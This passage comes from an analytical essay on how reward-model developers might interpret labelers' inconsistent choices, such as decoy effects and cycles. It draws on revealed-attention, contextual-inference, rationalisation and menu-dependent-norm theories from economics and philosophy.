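A person may also not consider an option at all. Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay (2012), in *Revealed Attention*, model a person who has one fixed ranking and always picks the highest-ranked option among those she considers. Their only assumption about what she considers, which they call an attention filter, is that removing an unconsidered option from the menu doesn't change which options she considers.

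Many ordinary habits satisfy this condition. Someone who reads only the first page of search results won't notice if a result on the fifth page disappears. Someone who looks only at the cheapest car and the safest car won't notice if a car that is neither goes off the market.

The assumption gives a rule for inferring preferences. Suppose she picks *x* from a menu, and removing *y* changes her pick.

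1. If she had not considered *y*, removing it would have left the considered options the same, and she would have picked *x* again.
2. So she did consider *y*.
3. She picked *x* while considering *y*, so she prefers *x* to *y*.

Masatlioglu and colleagues prove that if the filter is the only assumption, her choices reveal nothing about her ranking beyond these inferences and those that follow by transitivity.

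The rule can reverse the preference that direct choices suggest. In one of their examples, a shopper looks only at the first aisle of a supermarket, which has room for two products. Product *y* always goes in the first aisle, and *x* can't share an aisle with it because both come in big boxes. So she never buys *x* when *y* is in stock, and buys *y* when those two are the only products. When the shop has *x*, *y*, *z* and *t*, she buys *z*. If *y* sells out, *x* moves to the first aisle and she buys *x*. If *y* and *z* both sell out, she buys *t*. By the rule, she prefers *z* to *y* and *x* to *z*, and therefore *x* to *y*, the opposite of what her direct choice between them suggests.

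We can infer much less from the rule for the patterns that concern reward models. Suppose someone picks A over B, B over C, C over A, and A from the full menu. Removing B from the full menu changes her pick from A to C, so the rule implies that she prefers A to B, but it doesn't determine where C ranks. C might be her favourite, which she overlooks in some menus, or her least favourite, which she picks over A because she overlooks A.

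In the attraction effect, removing the decoy changes the choice from the target to the competitor, so the rule implies that the chooser prefers the target to the decoy, which we already knew. She might prefer the target to the competitor but notice it only when the decoy draws attention to it, or she might just as well prefer the competitor but overlook it when the decoy is there. The reward model should score the target higher in the first case and the competitor higher in the second.

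The rule also can't be used on pairwise data, because removing one of two options leaves no choice to make. It assumes that people make one definite pick from each menu, so a developer would first have to decide which changes of mind are real.

Attention filters resemble the idea that people choose only what they can justify, but the two restrict choice differently. In Cherepanov, Feddersen and Sandroni's *Rationalization* (2013), an option that a person can justify in a large menu remains justifiable in a smaller one. Under an attention filter, she may notice an option in a large menu but miss it in a smaller one.

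### When the menu itself is informative

Someone who can't evaluate the options well may also learn about them from the menu. In *Contextual Inference in Markets*, Kamenica (2008) considers a customer who knows her tastes are about average but can't tell how much quality she needs. If she assumes the firm chose its range to suit its customers, it makes sense for her to buy the middle model. This would explain the compromise effect, in which people favour an option because it is in the middle of the menu. Kamenica shows that the effect can arise in a market where consumers draw correct inferences from what is on sale.

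A similar inference can produce an attraction effect. Suppose the person is again choosing between a short answer (the competitor) and a longer one (the target), and the competitor is better for her. Half the time, reading the answers gives her a hint about which is better, and 70% of these hints are right. The other half of the time, she gets no hint and flips a coin. She therefore picks the target in 0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 50% = 40% of cases.

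Now add the decoy. Before she reads the answers, all six rankings of the three are equally likely as far as she knows. She then sees that the target beats the decoy, which leaves three rankings:

- target, competitor, decoy
- target, decoy, competitor
- competitor, target, decoy

The target beats the competitor in two of the three, so the odds are 2:1 in its favour before she has any hint. A hint for the competitor carries odds of 7:3, or about 2.3:1, which just outweighs this, so she still follows her hints. But when she has no hint, she now picks the target every time instead of flipping a coin, so its share rises to 0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 100% = 65%.

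If she compares the target with the decoy only 60% of the time and ignores the decoy otherwise, the target's share is 0.6 × 65% + 0.4 × 40% = 55%. Both shares match the original example, and her values are the same in both menus. Random utility models rule out a rise in the target's share when the decoy is added, but it can happen here because her estimates of the answers depend on the menu.

Using the decoy this way is a good policy because, across all menus in which she sees that one answer beats another, it raises her chance of picking the better of the target and the competitor from 60% to about 68%. It hurts her here because the competitor is better, but that is true in only a third of such menus.

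Whether the inference is reasonable depends on where the decoy came from. If an experimenter deliberately wrote the decoy to be slightly worse than the target, the target's win over it is no evidence of how the target compares with the competitor. A chooser who still favours the target is applying a sensible habit in a setting designed to make it fail. But the answers a labeler ranks together often come from one AI system responding to one prompt. These are much like three draws from the same pool, so the inference is reasonable.

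*The Role of Inference in Context Effects* reports a 1997 experiment that tried to measure how much of these effects comes from inference. Participants said where they thought the available products stood on a scale of price and quality, and the researchers used the answers to predict how the menu would change their choices. For the one set of products tested, inference accounted for two-thirds of the average effect, leaving a third for other explanations.

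### Giving less weight to labels that look biased

A developer can also try to detect a mistake and discount the label, without modelling how the mistake arises. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) does this for well-known biases in human judgement, such as the conjunction fallacy. After reading that Linda studied philosophy and cares deeply about social justice, most people say she is more likely to be a bank teller active in the feminist movement than a bank teller. This can't be true, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

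In their method, an AI judge estimates the probability *D* that the answer the labeler chose reflects a bias. The rationality assumed for that label, which multiplies the score difference just as attention does, is

$$\beta = \frac{1}{1+e^{-k(\theta - D)}}$$

where $\theta$ is a threshold and *k* sets how sharply the value falls around it. For the larger of their two datasets, Horter and colleagues used a threshold of 0.4 and a *k* of 30. A label with a bias probability of 0.3 then gets a rationality of 0.95, and one with a bias probability of 0.5 gets 0.05, which comes close to deleting it.

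Horter and colleagues tested the method on questions designed to trigger biases, each with a correct answer and a biased one. They generated the labels without human labelers, three favouring the biased answer for every one favouring the correct answer. They trained a reward model on these labels and then used it to train a 7-billion-parameter language model.

On the larger dataset, which covers 29 biases, the language model chose the correct answer 42.4% of the time before this training. Training with the same rationality value for every label reduced this to about 2%. The choice of value made little difference, as expected, because a common multiplier only rescales the scores. With the adjusted values, accuracy rose to 67.6%, and it was still 53.5% when five in six labels were biased. On the smaller dataset, the adjusted method reached 49.2%, compared with 9 to 10% for fixed values. However,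 that dataset had only 21 test questions, and the gain over the untrained model was not statistically significant.

These large improvements depend on how well the judge detects bias. For the 21 types of bias where it identified the more biased answer at least 85% of the time, accuracy rose by more than 80 percentage points over training with fixed rationality. For four types where it did little better than chance, accuracy rose by at most 1 point. Horter and colleagues also used questions with known answers to choose the threshold and steepness, and a few annotated examples of each bias to reverse the judge's decisions where they were consistently wrong.

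Another of their tests discounted labels according to whether the *question* was likely to trigger a bias, regardless of which answer the labeler chose. On the smaller dataset, this gave 9.4% accuracy, no better than fixed rationality, while using only the judge's view of the chosen answer gave 54.6%. So the benefit comes from giving a label little weight if the labeler picked one answer and a lot if she picked the other. The AI judge is largely deciding which answer she should have chosen, and its weights are hard to describe as a measure of how carefully she was thinking. Inattention alone could at worst make her choose at random, but the labelers here chose the wrong answer three times as often as the right one.

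### Who decides what full attention would have concluded

For the Linda problem, an outside authority is easy to accept. Probability theory settles the question, and most people would presumably want an AI system to follow it rather than their first impression. Likewise, the experimenters knew which bar was closer to the target angle. An attraction effect between two acceptable answers has no such key, and different accounts of limited attention give different verdicts on the same choices:

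| What the decoy does | What she would choose with full attention |
|---|---|
| Distracts her from the competitor | The competitor |
| Draws her attention to a target she would have overlooked | The target |
| Gives her evidence about the target's quality | Whichever is better, which is usually but not always the target |

The obvious authority on what a chooser values is the chooser herself, given more time and better information. This is close to what Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose, and it makes the view partly testable. If labelers stop choosing in cycles when they have more time or more reason to take care, limited attention is a good explanation. But someone has to decide how much time is enough, what information to provide, and whether the decoy stays on the menu while the labeler thinks. Unless defenders of the view say in advance what counts as full attention, they can explain away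 any choice that still depends on the menu by saying that the labeler needed more time.

Horter and colleagues recognise that letting an AI judge overrule people's explicit feedback risks paternalism. They respond that they reinterpret choices only where long-running psychological research has shown that people choose less rationally. That is a fair defence of correcting the conjunction fallacy, but not of correcting the attraction effect, where the research shows that the decoy changes the choice but doesn't show which of the two choices is the mistake. A judge told to treat decoy effects as bias would discount choices of the target from the three-answer menu, and so push the reward back towards the competitor. In the example where the menu was informative, she made those discounted choices with more evidence.

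## The case for a stable preference limited by what the chooser can justify

A labeler can have all the time and information she needs, know which answer she prefers, and still pick the other one because she can't justify her preference. She might enjoy the ruder of two jokes but have no acceptable reason for calling it the better answer. More time wouldn't change her choice, because she hasn't overlooked anything.

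Cherepanov and colleagues built a formal theory of such choices, starting from a 1908 paper in which the psychoanalyst Ernest Jones wrote that people feel a need to explain what they do. This need affects behaviour only if people sometimes fail to find an explanation. The chocolate lover in Kellogg Insight's *Rationalization in Decision Making* (2009) tells herself that chocolate contains antioxidants, but if she can always find such an excuse, she will eat as much as she would if she didn't need one.

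### Preferences and rationales

In the theory, the chooser has one stable preference and a set of rationales. A rationale is a story that ranks some options above others. It need not match her preference, and it may leave some options unranked. A rationale justifies an option if it ranks that option above everything else on the menu. The chooser picks the option she most prefers among those that at least one rationale justifies.

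In Cherepanov and colleagues' main example, a woman who can either work or see a film sees the film. When she can also visit a relative in hospital, she stays at work. She likes the film best, then work, then the hospital visit, and she has two rationales:

- Her work is urgent, so working is better than the film or the visit.
- Her work can wait, so the visit is best, then the film, then work.

When she can only work or see the film, the second rationale justifies the film, so she goes. When she can also visit the hospital, that rationale justifies the visit instead. She can now justify only working or visiting, and she prefers working, so she works. Her choices violate the weak axiom, although her preference never changed.

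### Why smaller menus reveal more

The theory's main property follows from the definition of a rationale:

1. If she can justify an option from a large menu, some rationale ranks it above everything else on that menu.
2. If we remove some of the other options, the same rationale still ranks it above everything that remains.
3. So she can justify the option from any smaller menu that contains it.

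A person who can justify a choice may no longer be able to justify it when another option is added. Cherepanov and colleagues note that someone might be able to justify killing if her only alternative is to die, but not if some other action would avoid any death.

This property lets us infer preferences from choices that look contradictory. Suppose a chooser picks *y* from a large menu and *x* from a smaller one that still contains *y*. She could justify *y* from the large menu, so she could also have justified it from the smaller one. She picked *x* anyway, so she prefers *x* to *y*. By this rule, the woman in the example prefers the film to work.

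For rationalisation theory, the number of choices on each side doesn't matter. In a 2008 draft of the paper, Cherepanov and colleagues add the option of meeting an unpleasant relative. The woman picks the film when the only other option is work. She picks work from the three menus that also include the hospital visit, the meeting or both. If she sees the four menus equally often, Apesteguia and Ballester's method of minimising swaps ranks work above the film. Rationalisation theory still ranks the film above work, because each added option can remove her excuse in the same way.

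### Two tests of the theory

If constraints could take any form, we could explain every choice by claiming the chooser could not justify anything else. The property above prevents this, and Cherepanov and colleagues derive two tests from it.

| Test | What it requires | What passing it means |
|---|---|---|
| Weak WARP | If she picks *x* over *y* from the pair, and picks *x* from a large menu containing *y*, she never picks *y* from a menu in between. | Some preference and set of rationales explain her choices, but the preference may be cyclic. |
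| No Binary Chain Cycles | The preferences we infer by comparing smaller menus with larger ones never form a cycle. | A single ranking and a set of rationales explain her choices. |

WARP stands for the weak axiom of revealed preference. Here, a menu "in between" contains both options and lies within the large menu.

The woman in the example would fail both tests if she picked the film again from the menu of four, which adds the unpleasant relative. Her choices from the menus of two and three imply that she prefers the film to work. But picking the film from the menu of four would show that she could justify it there, and so could also have justified it from the menu of three, where she chose work. That would imply that she prefers work to the film.

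Someone can also pass Weak WARP and fail the stricter test. Suppose she picks A over B, B over C and C over A, but reverses each choice when D is added to the pair. We would infer that she prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. If she picks D from the full menu of four and from no other menu, she passes Weak WARP, but no single ranking can explain her choices.

With only three options, neither test can fail. Every inference then comes from comparing a pair with the full menu, and it always ranks another option above the one she picked from the full menu, so the inferences can't form a cycle. The theory can therefore explain any combination of definite picks from three options, including every three-option cycle and attraction effect, so fitting one of them is no evidence in its favour.

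### Rules that eliminate options

*Sequentially Rationalizable Choice* (Manzini and Mariotti, 2007) describes a more specific process called a rational shortlist. The chooser first uses one rule to eliminate options, then picks her favourite from those that remain. For example, a car buyer might rule out foreign cars if any American car is available, then choose the American car she likes best.

A labeler who shortlists answers before choosing can produce a choice cycle. Suppose she prefers A to B and B to C, where A is a witty answer with a small factual error and C is a corrected version without the wit. She eliminates A whenever C is available. She therefore picks A over B and B over C, but C over A. Given all three, she picks B, because A is eliminated and she prefers B to C.

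We can express this as rationalisation by giving each option its own rationale, which ranks it above everything the rule doesn't place ahead of it. A's rationale ranks A above B but not above C, while the rationales for B and C each rank their own option above the other two. She can then justify an option exactly when her rule doesn't eliminate it. Cherepanov and colleagues use this construction to prove that every rational shortlist is a special case of their theory.

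Not every case of rationalisation is a shortlist. A shortlist eliminates an option only if a particular rival beats it, so an option that survives each rival separately also survives all of them together. Manzini and Mariotti show that shortlists require Weak WARP and Expansion, the condition that an option chosen from each of two menus is also chosen when the menus are combined. Expansion allows cycles but rules out an attraction effect in which the competitor beats both the target and the decoy in pairs, while rationalisation theory allows cycles and this attraction effect.

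### The film and the companion

Snyder and colleagues (1979) asked people to choose between watching a film in an empty room and watching one in a room where a person in a wheelchair was sitting. People tended to join the person in the wheelchair when both rooms were showing the same film, but tended to choose the empty room when the films were different. The experimenters designed the study so that a preference for one of the films couldn't explain this switch.

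Cherepanov and colleagues use the experiment to construct a chooser with three options:

- A: watch film 1 alone
- B: watch film 2 alone
- C: watch film 1 with the companion in the wheelchair

She picks A over B, B over C and C over A, and she picks B when offered all three. Snyder and colleagues didn't offer all three at once, so her choices are a hypothetical illustration of the theory.

The obvious explanation is that she wants to avoid the companion but can't admit it. She has no excuse for sitting alone when the films are the same, but when they differ she can tell herself that she prefers the other film.

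Her choices alone don't establish this. Because she picks A over B from the pair but B from the full menu, we can infer that she prefers A to B. That tells us that she doesn't choose B over C because she likes film 2 better. But it doesn't tell us where C belongs, so three rankings remain:

| Her preference, best first | What she can't justify | Does she prefer to avoid the companion? |
|---|---|---|
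| A, B, C | A whenever C is available | Yes |
| C, A, B | C whenever B is available, and A when both B and C are available | No |
| A, C, B | A whenever C is available, and C whenever B is available | Yes |

If her ranking is C, A, B, she would like company but can't justify joining the companion when she could watch a different film alone. This accounts for every choice she made, though it may seem an odd way to feel.

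### What else we would need to know

We need evidence other than her choices to decide between the rankings. Cherepanov and colleagues represent this evidence as permissibility assumptions, which are assumptions that she could have justified picking a particular option from a particular menu. If she could have justified picking an option and didn't, she must prefer what she picked.

Suppose she could have justified C when the only alternative was B. She picked B, so she prefers B to C. We already know that she prefers A to B, so her ranking is A, B, C, and she wants to avoid the companion. If we instead assume that she could have justified A when the only alternative was C, then she prefers C to A, because she picked C, and her ranking is C, A, B.

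The first assumption is more plausible, because most people could find a reason to sit with someone in a wheelchair. Cherepanov and colleagues suggest that what a person says about helping others, or whether she belongs to a religious group that encourages it, can support such an assumption. But the conclusion that she wants to avoid the companion depends on our judgement of what reasons she could have given herself.

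Evidence that a chooser couldn't justify an option doesn't help identify her preference. If she never picked the option from a given menu, we can remove it from the set of options she could justify in that menu without changing her predicted choices or her ranking. A developer who interviews labelers should therefore ask whether they could have defended the answer they rejected, because only a "yes" reveals something about what they prefer.

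Even a "yes" may be unreliable. In *A Theory of Ex Post Rationalization*, Eyster, Li and Ridout (2021) point out that a person may give a researcher a different rationale from the one she gives herself. Their theory concerns people who change their goals or beliefs to justify past decisions, but the same problem affects anyone who relies on interviews.

### Assuming as few constraints as possible

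When a person picks beef over ham, we usually infer that she prefers beef. But she may prefer ham and belong to a religion that forbids it. Economists normally ignore this possibility unless they have evidence for it, and Cherepanov and colleagues adopt a similar principle in their 2008 draft. They reject a model if a less constrained one explains the same choices, meaning one in which the chooser can justify everything she could in the first model and at least one thing more.

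In the film example, this principle eliminates the ranking A, C, B because it needs all the constraints of A, B, C plus some others. The principle doesn't determine whether A, B, C is better than C, A, B, because each needs a constraint that the other doesn't.

Cherepanov and colleagues justify the principle with a theorem. A ranking is *identifiable* if some set of permissibility assumptions would leave it as the only ranking that fits the choices. They prove that a ranking is identifiable if and only if it belongs to a model with no unnecessary constraints. A, C, B isn't identifiable because any permissibility assumption that is true in its model is also true in the model for A, B, C, where she can justify everything she can in the A, C, B model. Such assumptions therefore can't rule out A, B, C. The theorem shows that we could never establish the other rankings with this kind of evidence,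 but it doesn't show that people have few constraints.

When a person's pairwise choices don't form a cycle, the minimum-constraint principle implies that they match her preferences. When three pairwise choices form a cycle and we have no choices from larger menus, the principle leaves three rankings, each of which needs one constraint. The same three rankings tie when we minimise swaps.

Cherepanov and colleagues also prove that, whatever permissibility assumptions we make, we can infer that someone acted against her preference in a pairwise choice only if her pairwise choices form a cycle and we assume that her preferences don't. So a developer who uses the theory to overrule a labeler's choice has already assumed that her preferences aren't cyclic.

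### Evidence that people choose what they can excuse

In *A Model of Justification*, Ridout (2020) proposes a stricter theory in which each justification ranks every option. A person picks what she prefers among the options that a good and reasonable person might choose. This settles the film example without a permissibility assumption. If she can justify A over B, one of her justifications ranks A above B, so its top option among all three is A or C, and she can justify choosing that option from the full menu. But the preference ranking C, A, B requires that she can justify only B. The ranking A, C, B fails for the same reason, which leaves A, B, C.

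Several experiments that Ridout reviews suggest people look for excuses. Norton and colleagues (2004) asked people to choose between a man and a woman for a traditionally male job. In one version the man had more education and the woman more experience, and in the other these were reversed. People favoured the man in both versions, and cited whichever qualification he had more of.

In a study by Exley (2016), people chose between money for themselves and money for a charity. They kept more for themselves when the donation was risky and their own payment was certain, but also when their payment was risky and the donation was certain. No consistent attitude to risk explains both results. The choices make sense if people want to keep the money and use the difference in risk to justify keeping it.

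Haisley and Weber (2010) came closer to testing the excuse. People could choose a fairly equal split, or take a large prize and leave a stranger with a lottery over small prizes. They tended to choose the equal split when the lottery's odds were known and the selfish option when the odds were unknown. But when asked directly, they preferred known odds to unknown ones, and those who had just made that choice tended not to show this switch. Having rejected unknown odds themselves, they could no longer pretend that the stranger would like them. This is harder to explain as random error or a failure to notice the options.

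All these experiments concern fairness or morality. Ridout argues that people may also need excuses to appear rational or prudent, but in 2020 she knew of no experiments on this. The evidence therefore applies more to a labeler deciding whether an answer is unkind than to one comparing two explanations of photosynthesis.

### Hidden preferences in pairwise choices

Cunningham and de Quidt (2022), in *Implicit Preferences*, show how to look for hidden preferences using only pairwise choices. They describe each option as a bundle of attributes. In their example, a hiring manager picks a woman over a man if both have an MBA or both have a PhD. If one has an MBA and the other a PhD, the manager picks the man, whichever degree he has. These choices form a cycle:

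1. The woman with an MBA beats the man with an MBA.
2. The man with an MBA beats the woman with a PhD.
3. The woman with a PhD beats the man with a PhD.
4. The man with a PhD beats the woman with an MBA.

Cunningham and de Quidt assume that an implicit preference for an attribute has more influence when the options also differ in other ways. Under this assumption, the manager explicitly prefers women but implicitly prefers men. Cunningham and de Quidt applied their method to two existing datasets and found evidence of implicit selfishness, risk attitudes and racial discrimination.

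A developer could run a similar test on labelers. Suppose a labeler rejects flattery when two answers are otherwise identical, but picks the flattering answer when they also differ in content. This would suggest that she is drawn to flattery but won't choose it openly.

But Cunningham and de Quidt show that this kind of pattern can have three explanations. The manager may sincerely prefer men but follow a rule against choosing a man over an equally qualified woman. He may prefer men but want to appear to favour women, which is harder to do when the candidates differ in other ways. Or he may have an unconscious good feeling about male candidates that he considers irrelevant. He can ignore this feeling when gender is the only difference, but when the candidates also differ in qualifications he can't tell which part of his impression comes from gender.

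On the last explanation, his choice of the woman reflects his considered view and his choice of the man is a mistake due to limited computation, so the right reward would follow his choices between equally qualified candidates. On the other two explanations, he acts against his preference in those choices.

### Decoys and donations

In rationalisation theory, adding an option can't make another one easier to justify, so a chooser who could justify the target with the decoy present could also have justified it without the decoy. If we treat her majority choices as definite picks, she chose the competitor from the pair, so she prefers the competitor. The attraction effect must therefore arise because the decoy took away her justification for choosing the competitor, not because it gave her an excuse to pick a target she had wanted all along.

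It is hard to see how adding an inferior answer, the decoy, could stop the chooser from justifying the competitor. To justify choosing the competitor over the target, she needs a rationale that ranks it higher. Since the target is clearly better than the decoy, we would expect the same rationale to rank the target above the decoy. If the rationale is also transitive, it ranks the competitor above the decoy too, and so still justifies the competitor when all three are available. The theory therefore can't produce an attraction effect if every rationale is transitive and ranks the target above the decoy. It needs an odder rationale, such as one that ranks the decoy first, the competitor second and the target last.

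Some evidence suggests that justification matters in these choices. Cherepanov and colleagues cite Shafir, Simonson and Tversky (1993), who argued that people look for reasons to resolve a conflict between options and found more anomalies when people had to explain their choices to someone else. This doesn't show which option people would have preferred if they hadn't needed a reason. Treating the decoy as an excuse for choosing the target would require a different theory, in which a larger menu can create a justification.

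Donations fit the formal theory more naturally. In a field study of university fundraising, Berger and Smith (1997) found that some people gave a small amount when that was all the university requested, but gave nothing when it requested either a small or a large amount. In the 2008 draft, Cherepanov and colleagues explain this with a donor who likes giving a small amount best, then nothing, then a large amount. She has two rationales, which are to give as little as possible and to give as much as possible. If the only options are a small donation and nothing, the second rationale justifies the small donation. If a large donation is also possible, she can justify only the large donation or nothing, and she prefers to give nothing.

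By 2013, Cherepanov and colleagues considered this a poor explanation. They found it plausible that a donor could justify a small gift even if the university also requested a large one. If she could, giving nothing would show that she prefers it to giving a small amount. But under the theory, her other choice shows the opposite preference, so the theory can't explain her behaviour on this assumption.

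The draft also mentions a rival explanation, that people get satisfaction from doing what they think is right. Suppose the donor would selfishly prefer to give nothing but thinks she ought to give the largest amount requested. If the university requests only a small donation, she gives it to satisfy her conscience. If it also requests a large one, satisfying her conscience would cost too much, so she gives nothing. Both explanations fit these choices, but they differ on whether she would rather give a small amount or nothing.

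### Options noticed and options justified

The theory also has the same formal structure as limited consideration, which Lleras and colleagues proposed as a theory of attention. Unlike Masatlioglu and colleagues, they assume that a person who considers an option in a large menu also considers it in a smaller one. Replacing "can justify" with "considers" leaves every result about choices unchanged, so choices alone can't show whether a person was unable to justify an option or failed to consider it.

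Other evidence can sometimes distinguish rationalisation from limited consideration. The economist Thomas Schelling once went to a shop to buy an encyclopedia, found two on sale and bought neither, though he would have bought either if it had been the only one. Cherepanov and colleagues suggest that he couldn't explain to himself why one was better than the other. Since Schelling told the story himself, we can assume that he had considered both. Limited consideration would then imply that he preferred buying nothing to buying either encyclopedia, so it can't explain why he would have bought either one alone. Rationalisation theory can explain his choices, because he could have considered an encyclopedia without being able to justify buying it.

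### When a larger menu makes an option acceptable

The assumption that smaller menus make justification easier excludes some ordinary social rules. In an example from the economist Amartya Sen, a person feels unable to take the most comfortable chair but can take the second most comfortable. If someone removes the first chair, the second becomes the most comfortable, and she can no longer justify taking it.

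If we applied the theory to her anyway, it would give the wrong answer without any warning. Suppose there are three chairs and she always takes the second most comfortable one available. She takes the less comfortable chair from every pair and the middle one from all three. Her pairwise choices don't form a cycle, so under the minimum-constraint principle they count as her preference, with the least comfortable chair ranked first and the most comfortable last. Her choices pass both tests because there are only three options. A Bradley–Terry model trained on the pairs would learn the same wrong ranking.

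An anonymous referee gave Cherepanov and colleagues a related case. The chooser in the film example picks film 2 alone when she has all three options. Suppose she could also watch film 1 with her favourite person. She might then be able to justify watching film 1 alone, perhaps because turning down her favourite person would show that she just wants to be by herself. If she picks it, her choices violate Weak WARP. Cherepanov and colleagues accept that cases like this require a more flexible theory.

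### Whether a constraint is itself a value

Even if the theory correctly separates a person's preference from what limits it, a developer still has to decide which the reward model should learn. Cherepanov and colleagues describe a patient who wants a life-saving procedure but would refuse it because of a moral prohibition. Should someone acting on her behalf follow her preference or her choice?

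In the 2008 draft, Cherepanov and colleagues argued that judging a person's welfare is straightforward under their theory because she has a single preference. They are more cautious in the published paper, where they write that the theory can show when a preference and a constraint conflict, but that what this implies for welfare is unresolved.

The word "constraint" suggests that something keeps the patient from acting on what she really values. That is accurate if she refuses the procedure only because she fears her family's disapproval, and would accept it if they never found out. But if her religion matters more to her than survival, the refusal expresses her values, and a system that arranged the procedure would violate them. The formal model is the same in both cases because it records only that she can't justify the procedure.

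The film example makes following the preference even harder to defend. If the chooser's ranking is A, B, C, a reward model trained on it would favour avoiding people in wheelchairs. She may be ashamed of this wish and glad that something stops her from acting on it. But a labeler might find a short answer more useful and still pick a longer one because she thinks a conscientious labeler should reward thoroughness. If she would be relieved to learn she could ignore this rule, the developer has good reason to follow her preference for the short answer.

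Privacy can help show whether a constraint depends on an audience. Ridout suggests that people may reveal their true preferences when their choices are anonymous or when someone else carries them out. She cites an experiment by Hamman and colleagues (2010), in which people made blatantly selfish decisions when an agent acted for them. But someone who is less generous in private may still wish she were more generous. Her anonymous choices would bring a reward model closer to what the theory calls her preference, but they wouldn't show that she wants an AI system to act on it.

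A constraint that she endorses is plausibly one of her values. In the film example, she might sincerely believe that it is wrong to watch a film alone when she could watch it with someone who is there, but acceptable to go elsewhere for a different film. A single ranking of A, B and C can't express this belief, because whether it is acceptable to watch film 1 alone depends on whether she could watch it with the companion.

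## The case for treating inconsistent choices as values

A person can know what she wants, be free to choose it, and still violate independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), because what she wants depends on what else she could have had. For example, she might think it wrong to watch a film alone when she could have company, but fine otherwise. If labelers choose for reasons like this, a developer who corrects their choices removes part of what they value.

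### Norms that refer to the menu

In an example from Sen's *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993), a dinner guest sees one apple left in the fruit basket and takes nothing, because she thinks it rude to take the last one. If the basket holds two apples, she takes one. Her choices violate IIA, but they aren't confused. The same is true of someone who never takes the largest slice of cake or the most comfortable chair. Sen concludes that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the person's objectives, values or norms.

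Politeness can also produce a cycle. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, describes a guest whose friend offers her two pieces of fruit and keeps the one she leaves. She chooses a big apple over an orange and an orange over a small apple. But between the two apples, she chooses the small one to avoid leaving it for her friend.

A labeler could end up with a cycle in a similar way. Suppose she thinks a blunt answer is acceptable unless a gentler one makes the same point. She picks a short blunt answer over a vague one because it is more useful, and the vague one over a gentle answer that runs to three pages. She picks the gentle answer over the blunt one because the bluntness is now unnecessary.

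Some sensible reactions to a menu differ from refusing the last apple. In another of Sen's examples, which Bossert and Suzumura (2008) retell in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, someone accepts a distant acquaintance's invitation to tea, but stays at home if he also offers cocaine. She learns from the offer what sort of place she would be visiting. *Choice, internal consistency, and rationality* (Bhattacharyya, Pattanaik and Xu, 2009) separates cases like this from the last apple. We can state her concern about drugs without mentioning the menu, which only gives her information relevant to that concern. To explain what is wrong with taking the last apple, we have to mention what else is in the basket.

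One way to tell the two apart is to remove the added option. If the acquaintance says that the cocaine has run out, the person invited still stays at home. If another guest takes the second apple, the polite guest goes back to taking nothing. A commenter in the online discussion *Must humans obey the Axiom of Irrelevant Alternatives?* gives a related example. A gambler can have £10 if 1 + 1 = 2, or £30 if the smallest prime factor of 1,019,489 ends in 1. She takes the £10 bet. Then someone adds a £20 bet that 1,019,489 = 71 × 83 × 173, and she switches to the £30 bet because the factorisation looks right. Having seen it, she would also choose the £30 bet from the original pair, so her choices satisfy IIA once her knowledge is fixed.

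### Redescribing the options

An economist can make the dinner guest's choices consistent by describing her options more fully. She ranks "an apple while others remain" first, "nothing" second and "the last apple" third, and she always picks the highest-ranked option available.

Bhattacharyya and colleagues turn this into a general method. For each option, the analyst groups menus that are alike in every way the chooser cares about when picking that option. The option and the group together form a new option. Bhattacharyya and colleagues prove that redescribing options this way never makes consistent choices inconsistent and can make inconsistent choices consistent.

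Bossert and Suzumura instead use a norm to rule out options in each menu, and the chooser must pick the best of the rest. This resembles rationalisation theory, with the norm determining what she can justify. Bhattacharyya and colleagues object that people sometimes break norms. Someone who loves mangoes and hasn't eaten one for five years may take the last mango at a party, though he would never take the last pear. If a strong enough desire can outweigh the norm, he is weighing the norm against his desires, which makes it look more like a value than a constraint.

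Either method requires the analyst to know the norm beforehand. Bhattacharyya and colleagues therefore think redescription supports Sen's argument. When choices violate a consistency condition, either the chooser is inconsistent or the analyst has left out something the chooser cares about, and the analyst can't tell which from the choices alone.

### When redescription makes consistency empty

The method goes too far if the analyst makes the whole menu part of every option, because then no two menus share an option and no two choices can conflict. The philosopher John Broome illustrated this problem with a traveller named Maurice, whom Filipović (2024) discusses in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*. Maurice prefers staying at home to visiting Rome because cities bore him, and he prefers Rome to mountaineering because mountains frighten him. But he prefers mountaineering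 to staying at home, because turning down the mountains to stay at home would be cowardly.

If we split "home" into "home without cowardice" and "home with cowardice", his preferences form a ranking. Filipović then introduces Herb, who only wants a high return on his investment. Herb prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen and Volkswagen to Fiat, simply because he hates some of these choices when he sees the alternative. If we split "Fiat" into "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" and "Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen", Herb's preferences become consistent too. We can do this for any cycle, so transitivity rules out nothing if every redescription counts.

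Broome responds by treating two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Cowardice would qualify, but Herb's hatred would not. Filipović changes the story so that Maurice would watch a documentary about mountains at home, and would feel silly watching it after refusing to climb one. To decide whether feeling silly counts, we already need to know whether it is rational for Maurice to distinguish the two ways of staying at home, which Broome meant his principle to settle.

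James Dreier proposed instead asking Maurice whether he prefers mountaineering because he cares how it compares with staying at home. If he does, he should rank "home, having turned down only Rome" above mountaineering, even though nobody could offer him that choice. Mamou objects that another traveller, Mauricette, fails this test although her cycle makes just as much sense. She has the same three preferences, but hers come from the homesickness she feels when she goes to Rome and could have stayed at home.

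Dreier could repair the test by asking about every option in every comparison. Mamou thinks this puts an implausible burden on the chooser, especially in richer situations. The burden is more reasonable for a developer, because three answers compared in pairs give only six combinations of an answer and its rival, and someone has to give a reason for treating the cycle as a value. Unlike Herb, a labeler who says that bluntness is wrong when it is unnecessary has given such a reason.

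Filipović would rather drop redescription and accept that transitivity applies only in some domains. On that view, it could apply to an investor who cares only about returns but not to Maurice when he chooses a holiday. A developer would still need to decide which domain a comparison of two answers belongs to.

### Regret

In the regret theory that Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden published in 1982, a person cares about what she gets and about what she would have got from the option she turned down. Large misses hurt disproportionately. Suppose someone draws a ball that is equally likely to be red, white or blue, and three bets pay as follows:

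| Bet | Red | White | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $0 | $10 | $20 |
| B | $10 | $20 | $0 |
| C | $20 | $0 | $10 |

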